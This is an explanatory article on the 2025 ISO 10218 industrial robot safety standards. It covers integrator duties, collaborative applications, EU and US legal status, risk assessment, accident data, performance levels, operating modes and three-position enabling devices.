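# Operator supervision, safe stopping and shared workspaces in industrial robot safety standards

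## Robots, operators and the standards that govern them

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled arm that a factory can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting, stacking boxes or feeding parts to another machine. The main international safety standard for such robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it in two parts and revised both in February 2025. The standard sets rules for how a person may direct a robot, how the robot must stop, and when people may share its space.

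*Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO, 2025) defines four terms, each building on the one before. A robot is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, together with its controller and whatever people use to program it. A robot system adds a gripper or other tool at the end of the arm, plus the sensors and equipment that serve the tool. A robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. A robot cell is one or more applications with the protected space and the safeguards around them.

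In an example cell, a fixed arm lifts machined parts out of a milling machine and hands them to a worker at a bench. The robot is the arm, its control cabinet and the hand-held pendant for programming it. The application also includes the gripper, the program, and the parts with any sharp edges left by the milling. The cell adds the floor area, the fence, the gate and the opening at the bench.

The usual way to protect people from such a machine is to keep them away while it runs. The arm moves fast, carries weight and sweeps a space much larger than its base. An ordinary robot cannot detect people, so it follows its programmed path even if someone is in the way. A motionless arm is no safer to approach, since it may only be paused until the milling machine finishes. The typical cell therefore has a fence and a gate with a switch, and opening the gate triggers a protective stop. A protective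 stop is one that a safeguard or safety function triggers to protect people, and it allows work to resume in an orderly way afterward. The safeguarded space is the region that guards, sensors or safety functions protect.

A fence isn't enough, because some of the work happens inside it. Someone has to teach the arm its positions, clear a jammed part or replace a gripper finger. The worker at the bench also needs to receive the part. Much of ISO 10218 covers these cases.

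### Who answers for what

The robot's manufacturer follows ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), which treats the robot as partly completed machinery because an arm with no tool and no task can't yet be judged safe for any particular use. Part 2 gives the example of two loads, a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues. The manufacturer doesn't know which one the customer's robot will pick up, but can build in the means of control (operating modes, stops, limits on speed and reach) and measure how the arm behaves. For instance, Part 1 has a compulsory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, which the integrator needs to work out how far from the arm to place a scanner or light curtain.

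The integrator builds the robot into an application, follows Part 2 and is responsible for the safety of the whole application. That means assessing the risks, laying out the cell, choosing safeguards, checking that they work and writing the instruction handbook. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, the integrator is the manufacturer of the finished machine, so it signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The arm itself comes with only a declaration of incorporation, the document that accompanies partly completed machinery.

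"Integrator" is a role and need not be a separate company. ISO notes that users, meaning whoever is responsible for using the application, can also hold any of the other roles. A factory that buys an arm and bolts it to its own bench becomes an integrator. If it later swaps the gripper for a cutting tool, it has changed the application and has to reassess the risks.

ISO 10218 gives users who only run the finished cell more information than duties. Their duties to train people, maintain the safeguards and keep the cell as its builder intended come mostly from workplace safety law. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, argues in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that users are still unlikely to be able to ignore the new editions, because they have to keep up with the state of the art.

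These standards protect operators, who include anyone who works on or with the application. The technician who reprograms the arm and the cleaner who sweeps under it are therefore operators, as is the worker at the bench. ISO expects the integrator to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, if workers will predictably reach in early to grab a part, a handbook instruction to wait is a poor substitute for a safeguard.

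ISO assumes that operators are working adults in a workplace where public access is restricted or where nobody would reasonably expect the public to be. Laboratories, warehouses and pharmaceutical plants qualify along with factories. The standards do not cover service robots and consumer products to which the public has access, or medical, military, underwater and space robots. Coverage depends on the setting as well as the hardware. If the owner of the example cell put it in a showroom and let visitors take parts from the arm, Part 2 would not cover the hazards to those visitors. Part 2 also excludes certain hazards inside ordinary factories, including explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal or acid.

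ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but Part 2 excludes the hazards of mobility from its scope. If the example arm rode on a driverless cart, ISO 10218 would cover the arm's reaching and gripping, but the integrator would need another standard for the cart's driving, such as ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks.

### The family of standards and its editions

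Machine safety standards come in three types. Type A standards apply to all machinery, and the important one here is ISO 12100, on assessing and reducing risk. Type B standards each deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of control systems (graded in performance levels), and ISO 13855 covers the positioning of safeguards. Type C standards each cover one kind of machine, and both parts of ISO 10218 are type C.

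Where a type C standard differs from a type A or B standard, the type C provision prevails, but ISO applies this rule only to machines designed and built to the type C standard. An integrator therefore can't use one lenient clause from ISO 10218-2 to justify a cell that otherwise doesn't comply with that standard.

The type C text also relies heavily on the others. Part 2 incorporates dozens of standards by reference, nearly all with a year attached, and for a dated reference only that edition applies. A new edition of ISO 13855 came out in 2024, but Part 2, published in 2025, cites the 2010 edition. A builder who follows Part 2 to the letter therefore uses the older text on where to place safeguards.

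Part 1 appeared first, in 2006, and dealt with the robot alone. In 2011 ISO revised it and added Part 2 for integration. Those texts already named four methods by which people and robots could work together, but they gave little of the detail that a designer would need. ISO supplied it in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which is a type of document that ISO can publish on less agreement than a full standard requires. The four methods were:

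- safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot halts before a person enters the shared space and stays still, with its power on, while the person is there;
- hand guiding, in which a person steers the arm through a control mounted on or near it;
- speed and separation monitoring (SSM), in which the robot slows or stops so that it is never moving when a person reaches it;
- power and force limiting (PFL), in which contact may happen but its force and pressure stay below set limits.

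The 2025 editions absorb most of ISO/TS 15066, mainly into Part 2, and keep three of the four methods of collaboration. Hand guiding is now called hand-guided control (HGC). The fourth method, the monitored stop, is now listed among the general safety functions as "monitored standstill", which checks that a powered robot stays still and cuts its power if it moves. This change makes sense if collaboration means sharing space with a moving robot, since a monitored stop keeps the robot still whenever someone is near.

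Other changes in 2025 had less to do with collaboration. ISO clarified the reliability requirements for safety functions, added cybersecurity requirements, and divided robots into two classes so that very weak ones have lighter control requirements. It also added material from two technical reports, one on grippers and the other on stations where people load and unload parts by hand. Part 2 has grown to more than 250 pages, and Umbreit does not expect this to make designers' work easier.

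### Collaborative applications

The most visible change of vocabulary in the 2025 ISO standard is that neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". Manufacturers have for years sold light arms with rounded casings that stop when they bump into something as "collaborative robots", or cobots. ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative operation". Its reason is that "only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application."

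An arm with a low force limit can still injure someone if it is holding a knife. Suppose the arm presses on a person with a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Through a padded surface of one square centimetre (100 mm²), the pressure is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. Through a blade that touches the skin over one square millimetre, it is 50 newtons per square millimetre, a hundred times as much, although the arm and its force limit are the same. A freshly milled part with a burr along one edge is closer to the knife than to the padding, so the integrator of the example cell can't ensure that contact is safe just by buying an arm described as collaborative.

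A large, fast robot without touch sensing can also be used in a collaborative application if scanners around it reliably stop it before anyone reaches it. ISO allows the safety functions that make sharing possible to be built into the robot, provided by a separate protective device, or both. A collaborative application is one in which a person and the moving robot share a safeguarded space for at least one task. The handover at the bench may be the only such task in a cell that otherwise runs behind its fence.

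People in the trade still use the older word "cobot", as does Umbreit himself. It does little harm as a name for a type of robot arm, but it causes problems when a buyer takes it to mean that the finished cell is safe.

### Legal standing in Europe and the United States

ISO standards are voluntary. In the EU the binding text is the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC), which sets broad "essential health and safety requirements" and leaves the technical solutions largely to the manufacturer. At the European Commission's request, the European standards bodies draft or adopt harmonised standards to support these requirements. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the essential requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may take another route,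 but must then show without this presumption that the machine satisfies the law.

The last condition, "that the standard covers", limits the presumption. Part 2 doesn't cover airborne noise emissions, for example, so an integrator who follows every clause of it gains no presumption about noise.

The 2025 editions waited about nineteen months for this status. Umbreit reports that their listing had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright question after the Malamud case. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies sell. The European Commission published the references to the 2025 editions on 7 September 2026 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), and they took effect the same day. The 2011 editions also remain listed, so manufacturers can rely on either for now.

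Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, and the same decision repeals the whole list of harmonised standards from that date. The 2025 editions will have been harmonised under the Directive for only four and a half months.

The references do not carry over automatically. Article 20(1) of the Regulation, which the European Commission cites in its 2025 request for new standards, again ties the presumption to publication in the Official Journal, so the Commission has to list the standards again. It intends to list nearly all of them, leaving out only those that are clearly obsolete or withdrawn, as the trade association CECE reported in *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026). About 670 standards are under review, according to the European Commission's draft minutes of the April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Reviewers are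 comparing each one only with new or changed legal requirements.

If a standard does not fully meet a new requirement, the Commission plans to list it with a restriction, which withholds the presumption of conformity for that requirement only. According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, the Commission's worked example in October was a standard for two-roll mills, with possible restrictions on protection against corruption (roughly, tampering with software or data), the reliability of control systems, and moving parts. The robot standards could well receive similar restrictions, because their cybersecurity content is limited and neither part has a chapter on machine learning, for which the Regulation has new rules.

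In April the Commission expected to publish the first list in the third quarter of 2026, but by 21 October IBF Solutions was reporting that it was still in preparation and due before the end of the year. The completion date therefore matters for the example cell. If the integrator places it on the market in December 2026, the Directive applies and the presumption is secure. If the work runs into February 2027, the presumption depends on whether the new list has been published and includes the robot standards. Without that listing, the cell could still be lawful and ISO 10218 would still be good evidence of sound engineering, but the integrator would have to demonstrate compliance with each legal requirement individually. The use of harmonised standards remains voluntary under the new regime, as the testing company Intertek points out in *Why Harmonized Standards Matter* (2026).

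Relisting will not settle every conflict between standards and the law. At the April meeting, France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. On France's reading, the Regulation requires physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the meeting agreed that the draft needed to be aligned with the law. The dispute concerns the general standard, but a strict reading of the Regulation would also cause problems for any robot cell that relies on sensors instead of a fence.

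The United States has adopted the two parts as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, developed by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) and approved by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The standard is voluntary, and federal law has no counterpart to the EU's presumption. Legal responsibility falls mainly on the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. They must also follow general federal rules on guarding machines and isolating their energy during servicing. No federal workplace regulation deals specifically with industrial robots, but an inspector can use R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows a feasible way to reduce it. Having met the standard at installation does not protect an employer whose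 staff have since wedged the cell's gate switch shut.

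## Finding the hazards and setting how reliable each safety function must be

Before choosing safeguards, the integrator has to work out who does what in the cell and how each task could injure them. The 2011 edition of Part 2 explained how to do this risk assessment. The 2025 edition refers the integrator to ISO 12100 for the method and adds only what is specific to robots. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions clause by clause and concluded that integrators can no longer rely on a simple checklist to lay out the cell.

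### The ISO 12100 procedure

The procedure starts by defining the machine's limits, which cover its intended use, foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and how long its parts last. In the example cell, the arm has 20 kg of moving parts, carries a machined part weighing 5 kg and moves at up to 1.0 m/s. Suppose it delivers a part to the bench every four minutes, and a technician opens the gate six times in an eight-hour shift, mostly to clear jams. The space limit has to include the part in the gripper, because it sweeps a wider circle than the bare arm.

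Next the team lists the tasks people do. Part 2 used to name 10 kinds of task, mostly operating, setting and maintaining the cell. It now names 22, by Hartmann and colleagues' count, from commissioning through software integration and changes of application to reinstallation and disposal. The longer list is tedious but useful, because the team won't identify hazards or choose safeguards for a task that nobody writes down. When the factory moves the example cell to another hall, someone has to unbolt the arm, probably after the electrician has disconnected the gate switch.

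The team then looks for hazards in each task. ISO says in Part 2 that it can't list them all, since the sources of hazard are often unique to one application, so the team uses its annex of significant hazards as a prompt. The corresponding list in Part 1 has shrunk from ten groups to seven, because the integrator is now responsible for noise and hazards from the surroundings. The list in Part 2 now has a second table only for grippers and other tools.

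Some arithmetic shows why grippers deserve their own table. If the whole 25 kg of arm and part moved at 1.0 m/s, its kinetic energy would be ½ × 25 × 1.0² = 12.5 joules. If the gripper loses air pressure and drops the part from a height of one metre, the part lands with 5 × 9.8 × 1 = 49 joules, nearly four times as much. (Energy isn't the only thing that matters, of course. An arm that has trapped a hand can go on pushing.)

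The main hazards of the example cell might look like this:

| Task | How it can injure someone | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Taking parts at the bench | The arm or part hits the worker, traps a hand against the bench or cuts it on a burr | Remove burrs in the mill; leave room for a hand under the gripper |
| Clearing a jam | The arm finishes its interrupted move and pins the technician against the mill | Change the feed so that parts jam less often |
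| Wiping a sensor | The sensor's signal returns and the arm starts | Mount the sensor where people can clean it from outside |
| Teaching positions | The arm goes the wrong way at close range | Teach at low speed |
| Changing gripper fingers | Trapped air closes the gripper | Fit a valve that vents the air |
| Sweeping the floor | The cleaner slips on coolant or walks into the motionless arm | Fit a drip tray; park the arm out of the way |
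| Moving the cell | The arm sags or tips over as someone unbolts it | Supply a transport bracket |

The team then estimates the risk of each hazard from the severity of the possible injury and the probability that it happens. Probability depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the team judges the risk too high, ISO 12100 prescribes reducing it first through design, then with guards and protective devices, and last with information such as warnings and training. For the burr, this means changing the milling program so that it leaves no sharp edge, then keeping hands away from any edge that remains, and only then writing a warning in the handbook. After each measure the team has to assess the cell again, since the measure can create a new hazard, such as a fence post that someone could be crushed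 against.

For collaborative applications, the integrator must also assess each possible contact between a person and a moving part to determine which body region is involved, whether the machine clamps it or only knocks it aside, and how large the force and pressure are. The 2011 edition had no such step. The results help set the limits for power and force limiting. At the bench of the example cell, a hand trapped between the part and the tabletop needs a separate entry from a forearm that the robot arm brushes in passing.

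### Which tasks injure people

Accident records are only a rough check on the task list. US injury coding had no separate category for robots, so researchers have had to search written accident descriptions for keywords.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) confirmed 41 robot-related deaths by searching the national census of fatal work injuries and reading the cases found. Of these, 34 involved robots fixed in place, and in 32 of the 41 the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance is mentioned in 24 of the case descriptions. Seventeen of those descriptions give the type of work, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

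When production has stopped and somebody wants it running again, freeing a stuck part or wiping a sensor can supply the signal that a paused robot was waiting for. Layne describes several deaths that investigators examined in detail. In one, a light sensor was accidentally tripped and a robotic platform struck the worker. In another, an injection moulding machine began its cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. None of the robots in these cases was properly shut down and locked out, so a more reliable stop function would not necessarily have helped. Someone first had to foresee the task and make sure the robot had no power during it.

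The first robot death that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated, in 1984, follows the same pattern. A worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting it down. According to *Robotics*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, the robot pinned the worker between its back and a steel safety pole.

Nonfatal injuries differ from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents, mostly causing fractures of the legs and feet. The paper recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. On the example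 bench, a scanner set to detect a standing person could miss fingers reaching in for the part.

South Korean data cover more cases. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents from government statistics and investigation reports for 2009 to 2019. In 52% the robot caught or crushed the person, and in 36% it collided with them. Maintenance accounted for 43% of accidents and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, when people were removing foreign matter without stopping the robot properly, checking products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. If those cases count as interventions rather than ordinary production, the Korean and American records agree fairly well.

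The newest data come from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), for which three reviewers read 2,399 candidate claims and kept 1,076. About 85% of those were for minor injuries, with at most seven days off work. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of claims, overexertion for 21%, and falls, slips and trips for 11%. Falls made up 30% of the total cost.

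The Ohio claims also include many injuries that didn't require a moving robot. The power was off in 202 (28%) of the 724 claims where reviewers could tell whether it was on. People strained their backs lifting parts of a robot, or walked into one. In 165 claims, the injury was classed as "struck against an object", which means the person moved into the object. A protective stop can't prevent these injuries, so the table above includes the cleaner and the drip tray.

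All of these records miss cases. Layne's search left out words such as "manipulator" and "effector", and he thinks his count is probably too low. The size of the gap is hard to judge. EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, half as many again as Layne found over a longer period. Different definitions of a robot are a likely explanation. The severe injury reports cover only states where federal OSHA has jurisdiction. This excludes Michigan, which runs its own programme and ties with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count, at six each. Ohio's state insurer doesn't cover most very large employers, because they tend to insure themselves, and car plants are among the biggest users of robots.

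The records in these studies don't include near misses or any measure of exposure, such as how many hours people spent clearing jams as opposed to loading parts. Maintenance presumably takes up much less than half of the time that people spend near robots. If so, it is far more dangerous per hour than their other work there, but the size of the difference can't be calculated from these records.

The same gap weakens the evidence from Ohio, where claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the safety standards may have contributed, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. Their figures are also weak evidence about collaborative applications in ISO's sense. They classed 76% of claims as collaborative, but that category included assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and the data start in 2001, well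 before light arms for shared work were common. US deaths stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second. Robots became much more numerous over that period, so deaths per robot probably fell.

### What an assessment can overlook

Lee and colleagues also examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers. The first listed 27 hazards for a robot that assembles camera modules. The second listed 10 for a robot that loads an electrical discharge machine, which shapes metal with sparks. The third listed 33 for the installation of a robot that flips glass panels. In the first two cells, people handed over or collected workpieces within two metres of the robot, with no barrier between them.

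Each team assessed a different cell, and they did not all use the same method, so this was not a test of whether assessors agree. Still, two similar hand-loading jobs produced lists of 27 and 10 hazards, and the list for the electrical discharge machine contains no electrical hazards. For the camera cell, the assessors decided that 20 of the 27 hazards needed immediate action, "such as proper personal protective equipment". Goggles and helmets give little protection from an unfenced robot, and under ISO 12100, the team should try design and guarding first.

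The researchers, however, attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, trace two-thirds of injuries to causes that include operators' psychological and personal traits, and fault all three assessments for ignoring such factors. That criticism is reasonable, but one of their categories of unsafe behaviour, "access to dangerous places", also means that a person could get into a dangerous place while the robot was running. If the team treats this access as foreseeable misuse rather than a personal failing, it will fit a gate instead of ordering more training.

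System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when nobody is careless and no part is broken. It starts from control instead of tasks. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the machine, and lists the commands that pass between them. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each harmful case could come about.

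A task-based assessment has a row for cleaning the sensor that registers a finished part in the milling machine. The row looks complete because it lists both a hazard, crushing by the arm, and a safeguard, the gate. A technician has to open the gate to reach the sensor, and opening it stops the arm.

In an STPA of the same cell, analysts would examine the command that sends the arm into the mill and look for ways the controller could issue it while someone's hand is there. For example, the technician might reach in through the mill's own door on the far side because it is quicker than using the gate. The gate stays shut and its switch correctly signals this, so the controller sends in the arm while the technician is wiping the sensor. Every component has worked as its designer intended. The remedy is to connect the mill's door to the robot's protective stop as well.

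A task-based team could have found this too, if someone on it knew how technicians really clean the sensor. With STPA, the team has to ask the question even if nobody knows this. The method takes time, since a team studying a cell with 30 commands has 120 questions to work through before it starts looking for causes. STPA also doesn't estimate probability, so it can't be used to grade how reliable the added stop must be. The integrator needs the ISO 12100 procedure in any case, and STPA is most useful as a supplement where several machines exchange signals.

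### Performance levels and the risk graph

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. One example is the gate stop, which consists of a switch, some logic and whatever cuts power to the motors. Any of these can fail in a way that leaves the arm running when the gate opens. ISO 13849-1 grades the function as a whole by the probability of such a dangerous failure per hour, using performance levels (PL) from a to e.

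The designer finds the level a safety function needs by answering three questions about the hazard, as if that function were absent. The standard arranges these questions in a branching diagram called the risk graph.

- Severity: would the injury be slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious, including death (S2)?
- Exposure: are people in danger seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for long (F2)? As a guide, F2 applies if exposure occurs more than once in 15 minutes, and F1 needs a total exposure of no more than a twentieth of operating time.
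- Avoidance: could a person escape the harm under certain conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | S1, F1, P1 |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | S1 with either F2 or P2 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | S1, F2, P2; or S2, F1, P1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | S2 with either F2 or P2 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | S2, F2, P2 |

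For the gate of the example cell, severity is S2, because the arm could crush a head against the frame of the mill. The technician opens the gate six times a shift. If each visit lasts three minutes, the technician is exposed for 18 minutes out of 480, or 3.75% of the shift. This is below 5%, and the visits are 80 minutes apart on average, so exposure is F1. Avoidance is P2, because at 1.0 m/s the arm covers half a metre in half a second, and someone bent over a jam isn't watching it. S2, F1 and P2 give a required level of PL d.

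The result depends on assumptions that could easily change. If a bad batch of castings doubles the number of jams, exposure rises to 36 minutes, or 7.5%, which counts as F2 and raises the required level to PL e. PL e permits a tenth of the failure rate. Two competent assessors who disagree only about how often the machine jams would specify different hardware. They could also disagree about P if one imagines an alert technician and the other a tired one. ISO 13849-1 also lets the designer go down one level if the dangerous event is improbable, which requires another judgement.

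The bench requires a higher performance level than the gate. The worker reaches in every four minutes, which is F2, and P2 is hard to dispute at full speed, so a light curtain that stops the arm there would need PL e. It is cheaper to change the design so that the arm slows to 0.25 m/s near the bench. The worker then has a fair chance of pulling a hand away, so P2 becomes P1 and the required level falls to PL d. The lower level applies only if something guarantees the slower speed, so the speed limit becomes a safety function too.

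### Redundancy and fault detection

One way to meet a required level is to use parts that seldom fail. Another is redundancy, which uses two independent channels so that if one switch sticks, the other still stops the arm. A third is fault detection, in which the system tests itself and stops when it finds a fault. ISO 13849-1 classifies these structures in categories. Category 2 has a single channel with regular testing. In Category 3, a single fault does not disable the safety function, which in practice usually means two channels.

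The 2011 robot standard required PL d and usually Category 3. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article supplied by the chip maker Analog Devices and written by a member of the ISO committee, reports that the committee dropped this requirement for redundancy after years of debate. The committee instead agreed on a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

The figure comes from the tables of ISO 13849-1. It is the failure rate of a Category 2 system whose channel runs for 62 years on average before a dangerous failure, and whose self-tests detect 90% of such failures. Sixty-two years is about 543,000 hours, so the channel fails dangerously 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If the test equipment never failed, only the undetected 10% would remain, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The tabulated value is more than twice as high because the test equipment may already have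 failed when it is needed.

The committee member supports the change, arguing that redundancy was a poor proxy for reliability. Under the old rule, a two-channel system could pass with tests that caught only 60% of dangerous failures, although each channel would then have to last at least 43 years on average to match the new figure. According to the article, design errors are a bigger worry than random breakdowns in complex electronics, and two identical channels can contain the same error. Analog Devices sells the kind of electronics that would benefit from the change, including for depth-sensing cameras, but this commercial interest doesn't affect the arithmetic.

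Two channels still have an advantage, because the calculated failure rate depends on component data that may be wrong. If a supplier gives a mean time to failure of 62 years and the true figure is 20, a second channel still stops the arm when the first one fails. With a single channel, the test has to catch the fault before someone opens the gate.

The new limit, 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, is also less demanding than the article suggests. Each PL band spans a factor of roughly three or ten, and on a logarithmic scale the middle of PL d is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the limit falls slightly in the worse half. The article places it in the better half, which is true on a linear scale.

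In a fleet of 1,000 arms that each run 4,000 hours a year, a function exactly at the new limit would fail dangerously 1.8 times a year, and one at the upper end of PL c would do so 12 times. Each failure can injure someone only if a person relies on the function before anyone notices the fault.

### The 2025 defaults and robot classes

Annex C of Part 2 lists almost every safety function a robot application could have and assigns each a default level, so integrators don't have to work through the risk graph for every function. In the extract Umbreit gives for IBF Solutions, the protective stop, the enabling function and the limit on reduced speed all need PL d. An emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, needs only PL c. The lower level makes sense because an emergency stop is a backup for when other measures have failed, whereas the technician at the gate relies on the protective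 stop at every visit.

For each default, the designer can instead meet a safety integrity level (SIL) under the parallel standard IEC 62061. PL d corresponds to SIL 2. SIL 1 covers the failure rates of both PL b and PL c, so when the default is "PL c or SIL 1", SIL 1 is the less strict target.

Annex C appears to be binding, since ISO's table of contents labels it "normative", meaning part of the requirements. Hartmann and colleagues also call it normative, but Umbreit calls it informative, which in ISO's vocabulary means guidance.

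Despite the label, Umbreit explains that a designer may either adopt the default levels or depart from them after a more comprehensive risk assessment with more documentation. Part 2 has a separate informative annex with an example of how to determine the required level. These accounts leave it unclear how far a designer may lower the level. Hartmann and colleagues describe the values in Annex C as minimums, which would allow only stricter levels, while Umbreit mentions no such restriction. An integrator who wants less than PL d for a protective stop should expect to have to justify it from the wording of the standard itself.

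The default and the risk graph both give PL d for the gate, but for the bench at full speed the graph gives PL e. An integrator whose project file records PL e would find it awkward to justify using the table's default after an accident, which is another reason to slow the arm down at the bench.

Part 1 also relaxes the requirements for very weak robots. Under the 2011 edition, a desktop arm needed the same PL d as a machine that lifts car bodies. The 2025 edition puts a robot in Class I if its manipulator has a mass of no more than 10 kg, it can exert no more than 50 newtons and it moves no faster than 250 mm/s. A compulsory annex prescribes how to measure the force. Safety functions of Class I robots generally need only PL b. Every other robot is in Class II and must meet the usual higher requirements.

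A robot at the Class I limits of 10 kg and 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, a fortieth of the 12.5 joules calculated for the example arm and its load. With 20 kg of moving parts and a speed of 1.0 m/s, the example arm exceeds two of the three limits and is in Class II. Replacing it with a Class I arm would ease the requirements on the robot's own safety functions, but such an arm might not be able to lift the 5 kg part, which weighs 49 newtons and leaves only one newton of the permitted force to move it. The integrator would still have to assess contact at the bench, because the class describes only the bare robot.

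## Supervising a robot by hand, from the cell or from a distance

After settling how reliable each safety function must be, the integrator must decide when a person may direct the robot and what protects that person. A technician who teaches the example arm its positions stands within its reach, with the gate open. During production, the gate is shut and nobody steers the arm. ISO separates these situations into operating modes, which determine how fast the arm can move, which safeguards must be working and what the person must hold.

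### Operating modes

Every robot needs a manual mode for programming and an automatic mode for running the program, according to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article on the final drafts of the new editions. KAN is a German commission that deals with occupational safety in standards. In manual mode the robot normally runs at reduced speed, but a manufacturer can add a manual high-speed mode. The table below follows *Industrial robots*, a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) to the 2011 edition. T1 and T2 are the usual labels on the mode switch.

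| Mode | Purpose | Top speed | Gate and other safeguards | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reduced speed (T1) | Teaching and setting | 250 mm/s | May be open or inactive | Hold an enabling device and a motion key |
| Manual high speed (T2) | Checking a program at working speed | Full speed | May be open or inactive | The same, after deliberately selecting high speed |
| Automatic | Production | Full speed | Closed or active | Nothing |

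Under the 2011 edition, a manufacturer could leave the reduced speed unmonitored and rely on the enabling device alone if the risk assessment allowed it. A software fault could then have moved the arm at 1.0 m/s when the technician expected 0.25 m/s. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), from the robot controls maker KEBA, reports that the revised text requires safe monitoring of this speed for Class II robots, which include the example arm.

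The integrator should also check which point on the arm the controller monitors. DGUV measures the 250 mm/s at the tool holder. If the example arm swings about its base with the tool holder 1.0 m out and moving at 250 mm/s, the far end of a part that sticks out another 0.3 m moves at 325 mm/s.

Manual high speed is for program verification only. An arm can cut a corner or swing its load differently at working speed, so a programmer may need to see the finished program run at that speed before production starts. According to DGUV, selecting the speed takes an extra button press, and the selection lapses if nobody uses the enabling device for more than five minutes. DGUV also says there must be at least half a metre between the robot and the fence, so that there is somewhere to stand. In a cell with several robots, the arms' ranges can overlap, so a spot clear of one arm may be in the path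 of another.

Earlier editions also allowed manual high speed for watching the process up close with some protective devices switched off. KAN reports that the revision no longer permits this use. The published text still includes the high-speed mode, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the text strictly separates manual, high-speed manual and automatic modes.

The mode selector has to lock in each position, and ANSI gives a removable key as one way to do this. A technician who sets the example cell to manual and pockets the key knows that nobody outside can switch it to automatic. Access codes are also permitted, but they need more care because a colleague who knows the code can use it.

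### The three-position enabling device

An enabling device is a switch, usually on the back or side of the teach pendant, that the technician must hold in its middle position for the robot to move. It works like this:

1. With the switch released, the robot can't move.
2. A light squeeze brings the switch to the middle position. This permits motion but must not start it. The technician also has to press a motion key, and the arm moves only while both stay pressed.
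3. Letting go of the switch stops the arm.
4. Squeezing harder pushes the switch past the middle position, and this also stops the arm.
5. As the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, the switch passes back through the middle position. The robot must stay stopped until the technician has let go completely and started again.

A three-position switch stops the robot whether the operator releases it or squeezes it hard, because a frightened person may drop the pendant or clench it, especially if the arm has already pinned them. Older two-position switches stopped the robot only on release, so a clenched hand kept it moving. DGUV allows two-position switches only on old machines and says that robots built since February 2007 must have three-position ones. It acknowledges that two-position switches are more comfortable to hold for a long time, since the hand doesn't have to find and keep a middle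 position.

The motion key doesn't have to meet the reliability requirements that apply to the enabling device, so a fault could leave it permanently "pressed". The arm would then start as soon as the technician squeezed the enabling device. DGUV recommends telling people about this in training.

The enabling device also protects only the person holding it. If a second technician must be in the cell during teaching, the integrator must provide additional protection, such as a second enabling device, so that the arm moves only while both people enable it.

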